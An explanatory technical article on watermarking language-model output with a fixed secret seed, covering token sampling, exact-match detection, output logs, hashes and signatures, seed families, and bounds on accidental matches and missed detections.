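# A fixed random seed as a watermark: exact-match detection and why edits defeat it

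## How a model turns random numbers into text

A watermark in AI-generated text or images is a signal added while the model produces the output, too faint for a reader to notice but regular enough for a suitable program to detect later. The simplest kind uses the random numbers that most text generators already rely on. At each step, a language model has several plausible next words, and random numbers determine which one it picks. These numbers usually come from a formula that starts from one short number, the seed. Anyone who has the seed can run the formula again and get the same random numbers and, given the same model and the same request, the same text. A provider can therefore check whether a text came from a particular seed by generating it again and comparing the two. This comparison is almost always correct if the text is reasonably long and varied and nobody has edited it, but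 changing even one word makes it fail.

### Probabilities for the next token

A language model works on tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the text so far (the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already produced), the model computes one raw score for every token on the list. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

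pᵢ = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

Here aᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Each step is a choice from a finite list, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations.

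*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that takes a prompt and the earlier tokens and returns a probability distribution for the next token. A second procedure, the sampler, draws a token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and this draw is the only random step. The longer text then goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

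In an invented example, a model at temperature T = 1 follows the words "She put the keys on the" with "table" with probability 0.5, "shelf" with 0.3 and "floor" with 0.2, and gives every other token zero probability. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change these probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Close to zero, the sampler would almost always pick "table" whatever the random number was, so the text would carry almost no information about the random numbers.

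### Picking one token

The most common way to draw from a distribution is inverse transform sampling. This method places the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "table" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "shelf" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, and "floor" the rest. It then draws a number u uniformly, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and selects the token whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.62, the next word is "shelf". The chance that u lands in a stretch equals the stretch's width, so over many draws each token comes up in proportion to its probability. The order of the tokens along the line doesn't affect these frequencies, but it does affect which token a given u selects. Changing the temperature can also change the selection. At T = 0.5, the stretch for "table" extends to 0.658, so the same u of 0.62 selects "table".

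Gumbel-max sampling uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws a uniform number U for each one, converts it into noise by the formula −ln(−ln U), adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability, and takes the token with the largest sum. The noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, hence the name. One set of draws might look like this:

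| Token | Probability p | ln p | Draw U | Noise −ln(−ln U) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.20 | −0.476 | −1.169 |
| shelf | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −1.390 |
| floor | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.90 | 2.250 | 0.641 |

The next word is "floor". It was the least likely of the three, but its random number was high enough to make up for that, which happens with probability exactly one in five.

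*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) uses waiting times to explain why the chance of "floor" is exactly one in five. The quantity (−ln U)/p behaves like the random wait for an event that happens on average p times per unit of time. The sum in the last column is minus the logarithm of this wait, so the largest sum belongs to the shortest wait. (In the table the waits are 3.22, 4.01 and 0.53.) Suppose the three events run side by side, at rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability density for "floor" to arrive at time t is 0.2·exp(−0.2t), and the probability that neither of the other two has arrived by then is exp(−0.5t)·exp(−0.3t). The product is 0.2·exp(−t), and its integral over all t from zero upwards is 0.2, which is the probability that "floor" arrives first. Huijben and colleagues give the example of a poster session where students arrive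 at a rate of eight per hour and professors at two per hour, so the first person to arrive is a student with probability 0.8.

Both methods are in everyday use. In *DiFR*, a study of how outsiders can check a provider's computations, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report that most modern serving software, including the open-source program vLLM, samples by Gumbel-max because it runs more efficiently on graphics processors. Hugging Face's software library uses the inverse transform. Implementations also differ in how they write the rule. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a sampler that draws one exponential random number (−ln U) per token and emits the token with the largest ratio of probability to that number. This ratio is the reciprocal of the wait, so the sampler still picks the token with the shortest wait.

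Both methods are useful for watermarking because the chosen token carries information about the random numbers. Under the inverse transform, somebody who sees "shelf" and knows the three probabilities can infer that u lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Under Gumbel-max, they don't need the probabilities, because the chosen token tends to have a high U. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a watermark developed at Meta, gives the exact distribution of the chosen token's U. The mean of that distribution is 1/(1 + p), where p is the token's probability, which gives 0.83 for "floor" and 0.67 for "table". Words written without regard to the random numbers would average 0.5. The mean also falls to 0.5 as p approaches 1, so a word that the model was certain to produce is no evidence of a watermark.

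### Seeds and repeatable randomness

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that turns a short seed into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. John von Neumann's middle-square method, from 1946, is too weak for serious use but simple enough to work by hand. It squares the seed, writes the result with eight digits, keeps the middle four, and repeats the process with those four digits. From the seed 1111, the square is 01234321, which leaves 2343. The next two rounds give 4896 and 9708. With a decimal point in front, 0.2343, 0.4896 and 0.9708 can serve as three uniform draws.

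With the inverse transform, 0.2343 selects "table". The model then computes probabilities for the next token after "She put the keys on the table". Suppose these are 0.4 for "and", 0.3 for "before" and 0.3 for a full stop. Then 0.4896 selects "before", and 0.9708 selects the token after that. Anyone who starts from the seed 1111 gets the same three numbers and, with the same model and prompt, the same three tokens.

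Middle-square sequences soon start repeating, and anyone who sees one four-digit output can compute all the later ones. Cryptographers require that nobody without the seed can distinguish a generator's output from true randomness with any feasible amount of computing. A watermark that has to stay secret needs a generator that meets this stricter standard.

Hydari and Iqbal describe a model's output as a sample from a distribution until the generator's state is set. Once the model's weights, the full context, the sampling procedure, the generator's state and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is a deterministic function of them. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which is random by design but gives the same result on every run with the same seed. The sampling procedure includes the temperature, any rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw, and the choice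 between inverse transform and Gumbel-max, which use the same stream of random numbers differently. In practice, the output can still vary because small rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. Karvonen and colleagues found that somewhat over 98% of tokens agreed when two parties ran the same model with a shared seed.

Two different prompts run with the same seed use the same random numbers at every step but apply them to different probabilities, so the two texts will generally differ, though they are not independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports an experiment in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with one seed for all the questions in each pass. The shared numbers pushed unrelated answers towards the same letters, which made the proportions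 of A, B, C and D answers vary more from pass to pass. Their variance was 11.8 times what it was after the experimenters shuffled the answers across passes. When each question had independent random numbers, the ratio was 1.03.

### Provider, user and detector

A seed lets people repeat a run, and it becomes a watermark when somebody keeps it to recognise the output. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unbiased is essentially a sampling method, and that the inverse transform and Gumbel-max each correspond to a well-known watermark. Watermarking leaves the sampler unchanged but replaces random numbers that nobody keeps with numbers determined by a key.

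Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, describe a protocol between three parties. The provider runs the model and samples text using a secret list of random numbers, called the key sequence. It shares this list with the detector, who might be a teacher, a platform's moderator or the provider itself. (If a generator expands a single seed into the list, the two need only share the seed.) The user sends a prompt and receives the sampled text, then may publish it as it is, edit it first, or publish something unrelated that they wrote themselves. The detector judges whether the published text depends on the key sequence.

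Christ and colleagues describe a version that is about as simple as possible. The tokens are only 0 and 1, and the secret is a list of uniform random numbers, one for each position in the text. At position j, the sampler emits 1 if the j-th number is at most the model's probability for 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the inverse transform with two stretches instead of three. The user, who does not have the list, sees a response with exactly the same statistics as the original model's, and the detector can compare the response with the list.

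Someone who has the seed, the model, the settings and the prompt can regenerate the text and check for an exact match. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that detectors usually lack the prompt, because users tend to remove it when they publish, so they want a test that needs only the text and the key.

### Errors and quality

A false positive is a text that the detector flags even though nobody made it with the seed or key. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sets out common definitions for the field, defines the false positive rate as the chance that the detector flags any given fixed text when the key is drawn at random. Because only the key is random, a guarantee of this form covers every writer equally, however unusual their style. Detectors that look for typical features of machine prose cannot offer this guarantee. Christ and colleagues note that such detectors have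 led to false accusations against students, and that errors are more common for non-native English speakers.

A false negative is unaltered watermarked output that the detector misses. No scheme can avoid all false negatives without changing what the model writes, because a prompt with only one possible answer gives the sampler no choices that could carry a watermark. Zhao and colleagues use "robustness" for a watermark's ability to survive alteration. A test can have almost no false negatives and still have no robustness.

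The other two definitions concern the quality of the text. A watermark is distortion-free if any single output has the model's original distribution when averaged over all the keys the provider might have drawn. The averaging is essential because, with u fixed at 0.62, the example above yields "shelf" every time, although its probability is 0.3. "Shelf" comes up three times in ten only across all possible values of u. Sander and colleagues use the term somewhat differently, for schemes that guarantee the right probabilities for each token taken singly, and they note that this does not ensure the right probabilities for a whole response.

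A watermark is undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can notice it, however many outputs they request and however they choose the prompts. This is a much stronger requirement. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image model that, once watermarked, produces only excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture looks fine on its own, and the problem shows only when someone requests several. Using one seed for every request would be even easier to notice, because anyone who sent the same prompt twice would get the same reply.

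## The simplest scheme: one seed and a test for equality

The simplest watermark of this kind uses one secret seed. The provider restarts the pseudorandom generator from that seed at the beginning of every reply and samples as usual. To check a suspect text, someone who holds the seed runs the model again on the same prompt and compares the two texts token by token. This exact-match test is positive only if every token agrees and both texts end at the same place, so there is no score or threshold to set. Suppose the seed 1111 and the prompt "She put the keys on the" produce a text that begins "table before". A suspect text that begins "table and" fails at the second token.

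Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup draws a secret key, Wat uses the key to write a response to a prompt, and Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false. A scheme is sound if its false positive rate is negligible for every text, and complete if Detect almost never misses an unaltered response that took enough randomness to produce. The exact-match scheme doesn't quite fit this definition, because its detector needs more than the text and the key.

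### What the detector must hold

To repeat the run, a detector needs the seed, the prompt, the model and the settings. The prompt is the model's entire input, which in a chat service includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any hidden instructions from the provider. If the prompt had been "She hung the keys by the", with "door" listed first at probability 0.6, the same first random number, 0.2343, would have produced "door" instead of "table". The model has to be the same version, so checking a year-old essay may mean bringing back a model the provider has retired. The settings have to match because a different temperature can turn "shelf" into "table" with the same random number, as the example at temperature 0.5 showed.

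A teacher normally has none of these. The provider has the seed, the model and the settings, so it could run the test as a service, but it would still need the prompt. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out this obstacle, and Christ and colleagues raise it for student essays, which do not arrive with the prompt that produced them.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a scheme that descends from the Gumbel-max watermark he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. A commenter on the post imagines asking a chatbot to explain quantum computing from an unusual starting point. The chatbot opens with some remarks to the commenter, then begins the explanation with "Imagine a machine whose internal state". The commenter posts only the explanation on a blog. When the model chose the word "state", its probabilities depended on the question and the deleted opening, and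 the blog's readers have neither. Even recovering the question would not be enough for the exact-match test, because the regenerated reply would start with the remarks that the commenter cut.

A provider could store every prompt and regenerate the reply to each one. But checking one essay against a million stored prompts would require the model to process all of them, even if most of the regenerated replies differed from the essay at the first token. If the provider stored the replies too, detection would become an ordinary text search. Alternatively, the provider could compare the essay directly with the random numbers, without regenerating any text.

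### Storing the outputs

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) described and tested a searchable log in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The provider saves every output in a database. Anyone can then submit a text, and the provider reports whether its similarity to the closest stored output exceeds a threshold. An unaltered copy always gets the highest possible score, so the search found 100% of unaltered outputs from all three models tested. With 15 million stored outputs and a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written texts, it also found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection drawn from books and 80.4% in one drawn from Wikipedia. It did much worse on short texts. With 2 million stored outputs, it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and it worked best on those of about 50 tokens or more.

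Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why a log is not a full solution. It takes a lot of storage and requires organisations to coordinate, it could expose people's private conversations with a model, and it cannot cover open-source models, which anyone can run without reporting the results. Storage looks like the weakest objection, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 would fill only 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Coordination and open models are also problems for a secret seed. A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used would have to ask every provider either way, and someone who runs an open model chooses the seed themselves. The seed's main advantage is privacy, because the provider can delete every conversation instead of keeping a permanent record. Krishna and colleagues warn that even a log service that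 answers only yes or no could leak information about stored replies.

A provider can reduce this risk by storing a hash of each output. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length string, called a digest, from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest. Another reader of Aaronson's post suggested that Anthropic cut each output into chunks, store a digest of each chunk, and let the public look digests up. The detector would need neither the prompt nor the model. Someone who can guess a text could still confirm that the model wrote it, which matters for short or predictable replies. A different commenter asked what would stop the company from adding the digest of a text that its model never wrote. A secret seed gives some protection, because the provider would have to show a run that produces the text,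 but a prompt that tells the model to repeat a given text would produce such a run with almost any seed.

In *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, Brimhall, Weller and colleagues extend the argument for logs. They point out that a secret-key watermark requires outsiders to trust the provider, who could deny having produced a harmful text or falsely claim somebody else's. A provider who wants to trace a text to a user also needs a database of outputs, and the researchers doubt that a watermark adds anything to such a database. They propose building on transparency logs, the public records that browsers use to check websites' security certificates. The provider publishes a commitment to its stored outputs, which hides their content but prevents later changes, and can then prove to a third party whether a text is in the log. Existing transparency logs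 can find only exact matches, so Brimhall and colleagues use similarity-preserving hashes, which give similar digests for similar texts, unlike cryptographic hashes, which change completely when one letter of the text does.

A digital signature works without a database. The provider computes it from the text with a private key and attaches it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if a single character has changed, and it is impossible if the signature is lost, as happens when people copy and paste the text. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* treats information in a file's metadata as a separate approach from watermarks, which are part of the content itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic embeds patterns in the text that its model Claude writes and puts digital signatures in the metadata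 of generated media files.

| Method | What the provider stores | What it can reveal | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed with exact match | One seed and the model | A leaked seed lets anyone with the model produce matching text | The whole text, the prompt, the model, the settings and the seed |
| Log of outputs | Every output | A leak exposes users' conversations | The text, possibly altered, and access to the log |
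| Stored hashes | One short digest per output or chunk | Anyone can confirm a guess about what the model wrote | The exact text or chunk, and the list of digests |
| Digital signature | One private key | Readers learn who signed the text | The exact text, its signature and the public key |

All four methods show at most that a text passed through the provider's system. If a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the corrected essay still counts as the chatbot's output. Axios reports that Anthropic warns its text watermark may show up in human writing that Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated.

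### Comparing the text with the random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues keep the seed but detect the watermark without regenerating the text. Their detector relies on the link between each token and its random number, which exists whatever the prompt was. They illustrate this with the two-token sampler that Christ and colleagues also describe, except that low numbers tend to produce 0 and high numbers tend to produce 1. The detector adds up the differences between the tokens and the numbers, and a low total suggests that the text was generated from these numbers.

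Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. The seed 1111 produces the numbers 0.2343, 0.4896, 0.9708 and 0.2452, and the sampler writes 0, 0, 1, 0. The differences between the tokens and the numbers are 0.2343, 0.4896, 0.0292 and 0.2452, which add up to 0.998. A text with no connection to the numbers would average 2. Four tokens are too few to decide, since an unrelated text would score this low about once in 24 tries, but the evidence builds up with length. This calculation used only the text and the seed. Aaronson says that detection in the scheme Anthropic now uses, which is based on Google's SynthID, likewise takes only the tokens and the key, without the prompt or the probabilities.

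### A perfect single reply, repeated for ever

Even with the prompt problem solved, a provider who uses one seed for everything will give users very little variety. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) gives an extreme example. The model writes strings of n bits, all equally likely. The provider draws one string at random, keeps it as the secret key, and returns it for every request.

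This scheme is distortion-free because, before the provider draws the key, each string has probability 1/2ⁿ of being the reply, as in the original model. Detection is also easy, since the detector only has to compare a text with the key. Every unaltered output passes, and any text fixed before the key is drawn passes for only one key in 2ⁿ. However, after one request, the user knows every future reply. With n = 20, two replies from the original model would match about once in a million tries, while two from the watermarked model always match. A user can therefore notice the watermark after two requests, so the scheme is far from undetectable.

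The example is a special case because 0 and 1 have equal probability at every step. A given random number therefore selects the same bit whatever the prompt is, so the seed alone determines the reply. A real language model's replies vary with the prompt, but with a fixed seed the same prompt gets the same reply each time. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who dislikes an answer, asks for another and may get the first one again.

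A watermark is weakly distortion-free if each reply, taken alone, has the original model's distribution, which is the sense of "distortion-free" used so far. It is strongly distortion-free if any number of replies, taken together, have the same joint distribution as independent runs of the original model. In Golowich and Moitra's example, two replies both equal a particular string with probability 1/2ⁿ, but independent runs would give 1/2²ⁿ. Wu and colleagues prove that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free once keys repeat, because a detectable signal under a repeated key is a correlation between replies.

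Replies to different prompts are also correlated. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) analyses a provider who uses the same string of random bits, stored as the key, for every call. This watermark is distortion-free, and it survives heavy editing if the detector measures the edit distance between the text and the key. But each token in a reply is biased towards the key bit at the same position, so a chatbot might favour certain words at the start of all its answers. Christ and Gunn grant that a watermark may not need to be undetectable if the outputs remain good, but they prefer the stricter standard because nobody can measure quality across everything people use a model for.

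### More seeds, more work

To vary its replies to the same request, a provider can keep ℓ seeds and pick one at random each time. After r identical requests, the chance that the provider has not used a particular seed is (1 − 1/ℓ)ʳ, so the expected number of different replies is ℓ(1 − (1 − 1/ℓ)ʳ), provided that each seed gives a different text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* for watermarks that start each reply at a random point in a fixed key, and it applies equally to a set of seeds.

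They turned the formula into a test that any user can run. The user sends the prompt "This is the story of" many times and counts the distinct replies. An unwatermarked model keeps producing new stories, while a model with a limited key starts to repeat itself. In their experiments, the test worked even for keys much longer than a provider would use in practice.

Christ and Gunn describe the price of a larger family. The stored key grows in proportion to ℓ, and so does the detector's work. Computing the edit distance between a text and one seed's random bits takes on the order of n² steps for a text of n tokens, and the detector has to do this for every seed, which makes n²ℓ steps in total. For a text of 500 tokens, the numbers come out as follows:

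| Seeds in the family | Different replies expected from 1,000 identical requests | Requests needed for an even chance of a repeat | Detector's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (a repeat is certain) | 250,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 13 | 25 million |
| 10,000 | 952 | 119 | 2.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 1,178 | 250 billion |

The provider can avoid the growth in key length by computing the whole family from one short master seed. The detector's work is harder to avoid. Multiplying the family by 100 means detection takes 100 times as much computation, but a user needs only about ten times as many requests to see a repeat. Christ and Gunn conclude that if a detector can search the family in a reasonable time, someone without the key can also tell watermarked output from unwatermarked output in a reasonable time.

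Testing a large family of seeds takes less computation with exact matching than with edit distance, at least when the detector has the prompt. The detector can run the suspect text through the model once, record the probabilities at each position, and then check whether each seed's random numbers would have selected the text's tokens. Most wrong seeds fail within the first few tokens, so testing a million seeds takes one run of the model and a few million simple comparisons.

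Using more keys also gives an unwatermarked text more chances to match. Wu and colleagues show that if one key has a false positive rate of p, then M keys have a rate of 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. At a rate of one in a thousand per key, a thousand keys would flag 63% of unwatermarked texts. They infer that the number of keys must stay limited, but this assumes a fixed threshold. A provider can require stronger evidence for each key, and lowering the rate to one in a million per key would reduce the overall rate to about one in a thousand. Longer texts supply that evidence quickly, so for most providers the detector's running time will limit the number of keys before false positives do.

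Kuditipudi and colleagues use one long key sequence and begin each reply at a random position in it. This saves storing separate seeds, but the number of different replies to a prompt still can't exceed the number of positions in the sequence. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, loosen this limit. The older sampler moves through the key one position at a time, returning to the start after the end, while theirs jumps at each step to one of the next d positions, chosen at random. Each token multiplies the number of possible routes by d, so variety grows exponentially with the length of the text. Setting d = 1 gives the older scheme. The detector builds up the best-fitting route step by step, and its running time grows only with the text length times the key length. Wang and Shang offer a proof of undetectability only for a separate, theoretical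 construction, not for this practical version.

A fixed key reduces variety less when it doesn't determine the whole output. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes an image watermark that chooses among several candidate pictures for the same prompt. Because the candidates differ from one request to the next, the method can reuse one key and keep essentially the same diversity as the unwatermarked model, as measured by the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a collection. In exchange, each picture carries a weaker signal. In a test on OpenAI's image service with eight candidates per picture, the detector scored pictures in batches of five and would rank a watermarked batch above an unwatermarked one about 98% of the time.

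Christ and Gunn solve this by drawing a fresh seed for every reply from a pseudorandom code. Its codewords share a hidden structure that only the key holder can recognise, so the detector's running time no longer depends on the variety of the replies.

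## Why an exact match is strong evidence

Someone who has never seen the seed could, by luck, write exactly the text that the seed produces. The chance of this depends on how predictable the text is to the model. It is negligible for most texts of a few paragraphs, but can be as high as one half for short stock answers.

### The chance of an accidental match

After "She put the keys on the", the model in the running example gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and then "before" a probability of 0.3. Suppose a novelist has already continued the same sentence with "table before", and the provider draws its random numbers afterwards. The two random numbers are independent, so the provider reproduces the novelist's two words with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

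The same multiplication works for any length. Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens of a text y, including the marker that ends it. Over all the keys that the provider might draw,

P(x yields y) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = p(y | x)

For every distortion-free sampler, the chance that a human-written text matches the watermarked output by accident equals the probability the model gives that text. An eccentric writer is therefore less likely to be falsely flagged than a conventional one, because the model gives eccentric text a lower probability. If the sampler's settings discard unlikely tokens and the text contains one of them, an accidental match is impossible.

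These products soon become unwieldy, so it is easier to add up surprisals. The surprisal of a text, −log₂ p(y | x) bits, is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. For "table before" it is 1 + 1.74 = 2.74 bits. A text with a surprisal of s bits has a 2⁻ˢ chance of matching by accident. Christ and colleagues call this quantity empirical entropy and describe it as the number of random bits needed to draw the text from the model's distribution. Its average over all replies to a prompt is the ordinary entropy, which a provider can estimate from a few samples. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) used four 100-token replies per prompt.

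A 200-token text with 2 bits of surprisal per token has a total surprisal of 400 bits, so its chance of an accidental match is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. A stock answer of ten tokens with 0.1 bit each has a total surprisal of 1 bit. Half of all keys produce it, so a person who writes the same ten tokens will match half the time. Long texts can be just as predictable. If a user asks for the Gettysburg Address, a model that has memorised the speech gives each word a probability close to 1. Nearly every key yields the speech, so a match with a copy on a history website is no evidence that the model generated that copy.

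### Searching a large archive

A provider that has stored N pairs of prompts and seeds can compare a suspect text with the output of each pair, which gives an innocent text N chances to match. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So

P(any match) ≤ p(y | x₁) + p(y | x₂) + … + p(y | x_N)

The rule does not require the events to be independent, so it applies even if many of the pairs share a seed. With 2⁴⁰ stored generations (about 1.1 trillion) and a text that has at least 400 bits of surprisal under every stored prompt, the chance of any accidental match is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁶⁰.

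The essay must be unlikely under every stored prompt. If even one prompt asks the chatbot to repeat the essay, it adds a term close to 1, and the sum no longer protects against a false match.

Two bits per token is also optimistic for many current models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's effective number of choices per token, the base-2 logarithm of which is the average surprisal in bits. For creative stories, one model had 4.05 effective choices before fine-tuning and 2.17 after training on example answers and human preferences. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had only 1.28 when it answered science and mathematics questions at a lower temperature. The table applies the union bound to these figures and adds the stock answer's 0.1 bit per token for comparison.

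| Kind of text | Bits per token | Surprisal of 200 tokens | Chance of any match among 2⁴⁰ generations | Tokens needed to bring that chance to 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, before fine-tuning | 2.02 | 404 bits | at most 2⁻³⁶⁴ | 35 |
| Stories, after fine-tuning | 1.12 | 224 bits | at most 2⁻¹⁸⁴ | 63 |
| Science and mathematics answers | 0.36 | 71 bits | at most 2⁻³¹ | 197 |
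| Stock phrases | 0.1 | 20 bits | no useful limit | 700 |

These are averages, and surprisal isn't spread evenly through a reply. Yang and colleagues found that models usually become more predictable as they go on. Fine-tuning also made openings much more predictable, in some cases cutting the effective choices per token from 12 to 1.2, which is about a quarter of a bit. A fixed minimum length is therefore a poor safeguard. Anyone who can run the exact-match test already has the model and the prompt, so they can compute the surprisal of the text being tested and report it with the result.

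### Why no detector can rescue predictable text

A better detector would not help with the stock answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, work out the best possible performance of any watermark that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Suppose the detector may flag any fixed text with probability at most α, and the model writes a particular text with probability p. The model cannot write this text and have it flagged more often than the detector would flag it anyway, which is at most α. If p is larger than α, the detector must miss the text at least p − α of the time. Adding this up over all possible replies gives the lowest achievable miss rate:

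miss rate ≥ Σ (p(y) − α), summed over the texts y with p(y) > α

For the stock answer, p is 0.5. With α at 0.01, the detector misses at least 49% of all replies to that prompt, or 98% of the stock answers. If every possible reply has a probability below α, the formula gives zero.

Huang and colleagues also find that an exact-match test reaches this limit. It flags only the one text that the model produced with the key. When that text is too predictable, the test usually flags nothing, which keeps the false positive rate below α. So for unaltered text, no other test with the same false positive limit has a lower miss rate.

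He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, show that changing the model's output lowers the limit, but redesigning the shared random numbers does not. If the provider may move up to 0.1 of the total probability from some replies to others, the miss rate in the example can fall from 0.49 to 0.39 at best. The model would then give its stock answer less often, which makes its replies worse if that answer is the correct one.

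Kuditipudi and colleagues define the watermark potential of a text as 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. It is 0 if only one token was possible at each step and close to 1 if every token was unlikely. In their samples, it averaged 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Their Lemma 2.2 concerns a detector that has to distinguish watermarked text from text that the same model wrote without the key. Imagine that both versions of the model answer the same prompt and happen to write the same reply. The detector then has the same text and the same key in both cases, so its answer must be wrong for one of them. The false negative and false positive rates therefore add up to at least the probability of such a coincidence. The lemma expresses this in terms of the watermark potential a(Y) of a reply Y with m tokens:

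false negative rate + false positive rate ≥ E[exp(−c·m·a(Y))]

E averages over the model's replies, counting as zero any reply that contains a token with probability below exp(−c/2). The lemma allows any positive c, but an inequality in its proof holds only if c is at least 2 ln 2, about 1.39, so c = 2 is safe. Each of the stock answer's ten tokens has probability 0.933 and therefore potential 0.067, which makes the exponential exp(−2 × 10 × 0.067) = 0.26. The answer appears half the time, so it adds 0.13 to the bound. The true figure is higher, because two independent runs both give the stock answer with probability 0.25. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma is not tight. For 200 tokens with a potential of 0.28, the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁹, so the lemma does not rule out detecting text of that length.

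A high average surprisal does not guarantee that most replies are detectable. Christ and colleagues construct a model that usually stops at once but occasionally writes a long random string. If such a model stops at once 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits, its average surprisal is more than 100 bits, but only about 1% of its replies can carry a watermark. Their definition of completeness therefore applies to each response rather than to the average.

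Detectors that tolerate edits need even more surprisal. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass) presents a scheme that survives random substitutions if a constant fraction of the tokens have one bit of surprisal each. Earlier schemes of this kind needed an amount that grew with the size of the vocabulary.

### Conditions for the calculation

The chance of a match is p(y | x) only if the text is independent of the key. If a student memorises a chatbot's paragraph and types it out later, the text still depends on the key, and the match correctly shows that the words came from the chatbot.

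Independently written texts can be alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long passages in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, where identical texts score 1. This dispute makes little difference for an exact match. A reply that many models would write has a high p(y | x), so the calculation already allows for the coincidence, and a shared passage is not a match unless the rest of the reply is also the same.

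The calculation also assumes that the random numbers are uniform and independent, which a weak generator does not ensure. For example, a text might have 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5 and each first in the model's list. The product rule gives a chance of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. But with the middle-square method, the ten seeds 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on up to 9000 produce only zeros, and a zero always selects the first token. At least ten of the 10,000 possible seeds therefore yield this text, so the real chance is at least one in a thousand. A cryptographic generator prevents this because, by definition, nobody can feasibly distinguish its output from true randomness. If people writing without the seed could match the generator's output noticeably more often than p(y | x), their matches could be used to tell the two apart.

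The seed must stay secret. It must also be uncommon, because two strangers who run the same open model on the same prompt with the seed 42 will get the same text.

The provider must also have fixed the seed before anyone saw the suspect text. A text with 20 bits of surprisal matches about one seed in a million, so an accuser who tries five million seeds afterwards will almost certainly find one that fits. Every seed or prompt tried adds a term to the union bound. A provider can guard against the charge that it searched for a match by publishing a commitment to its seed in advance and keeping dated records of prompts.

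Finally, the seed must be long enough. A seed of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so a prompt can have at most 2ᵇ different replies. This also limits how small the error rate can be. If at least one 32-bit seed produces a given text, a randomly drawn seed produces it with probability at least 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion, even if the text has 400 bits of surprisal. Someone else who ran the same open model with a different random seed could have produced such a text. With a 256-bit seed, the minimum is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

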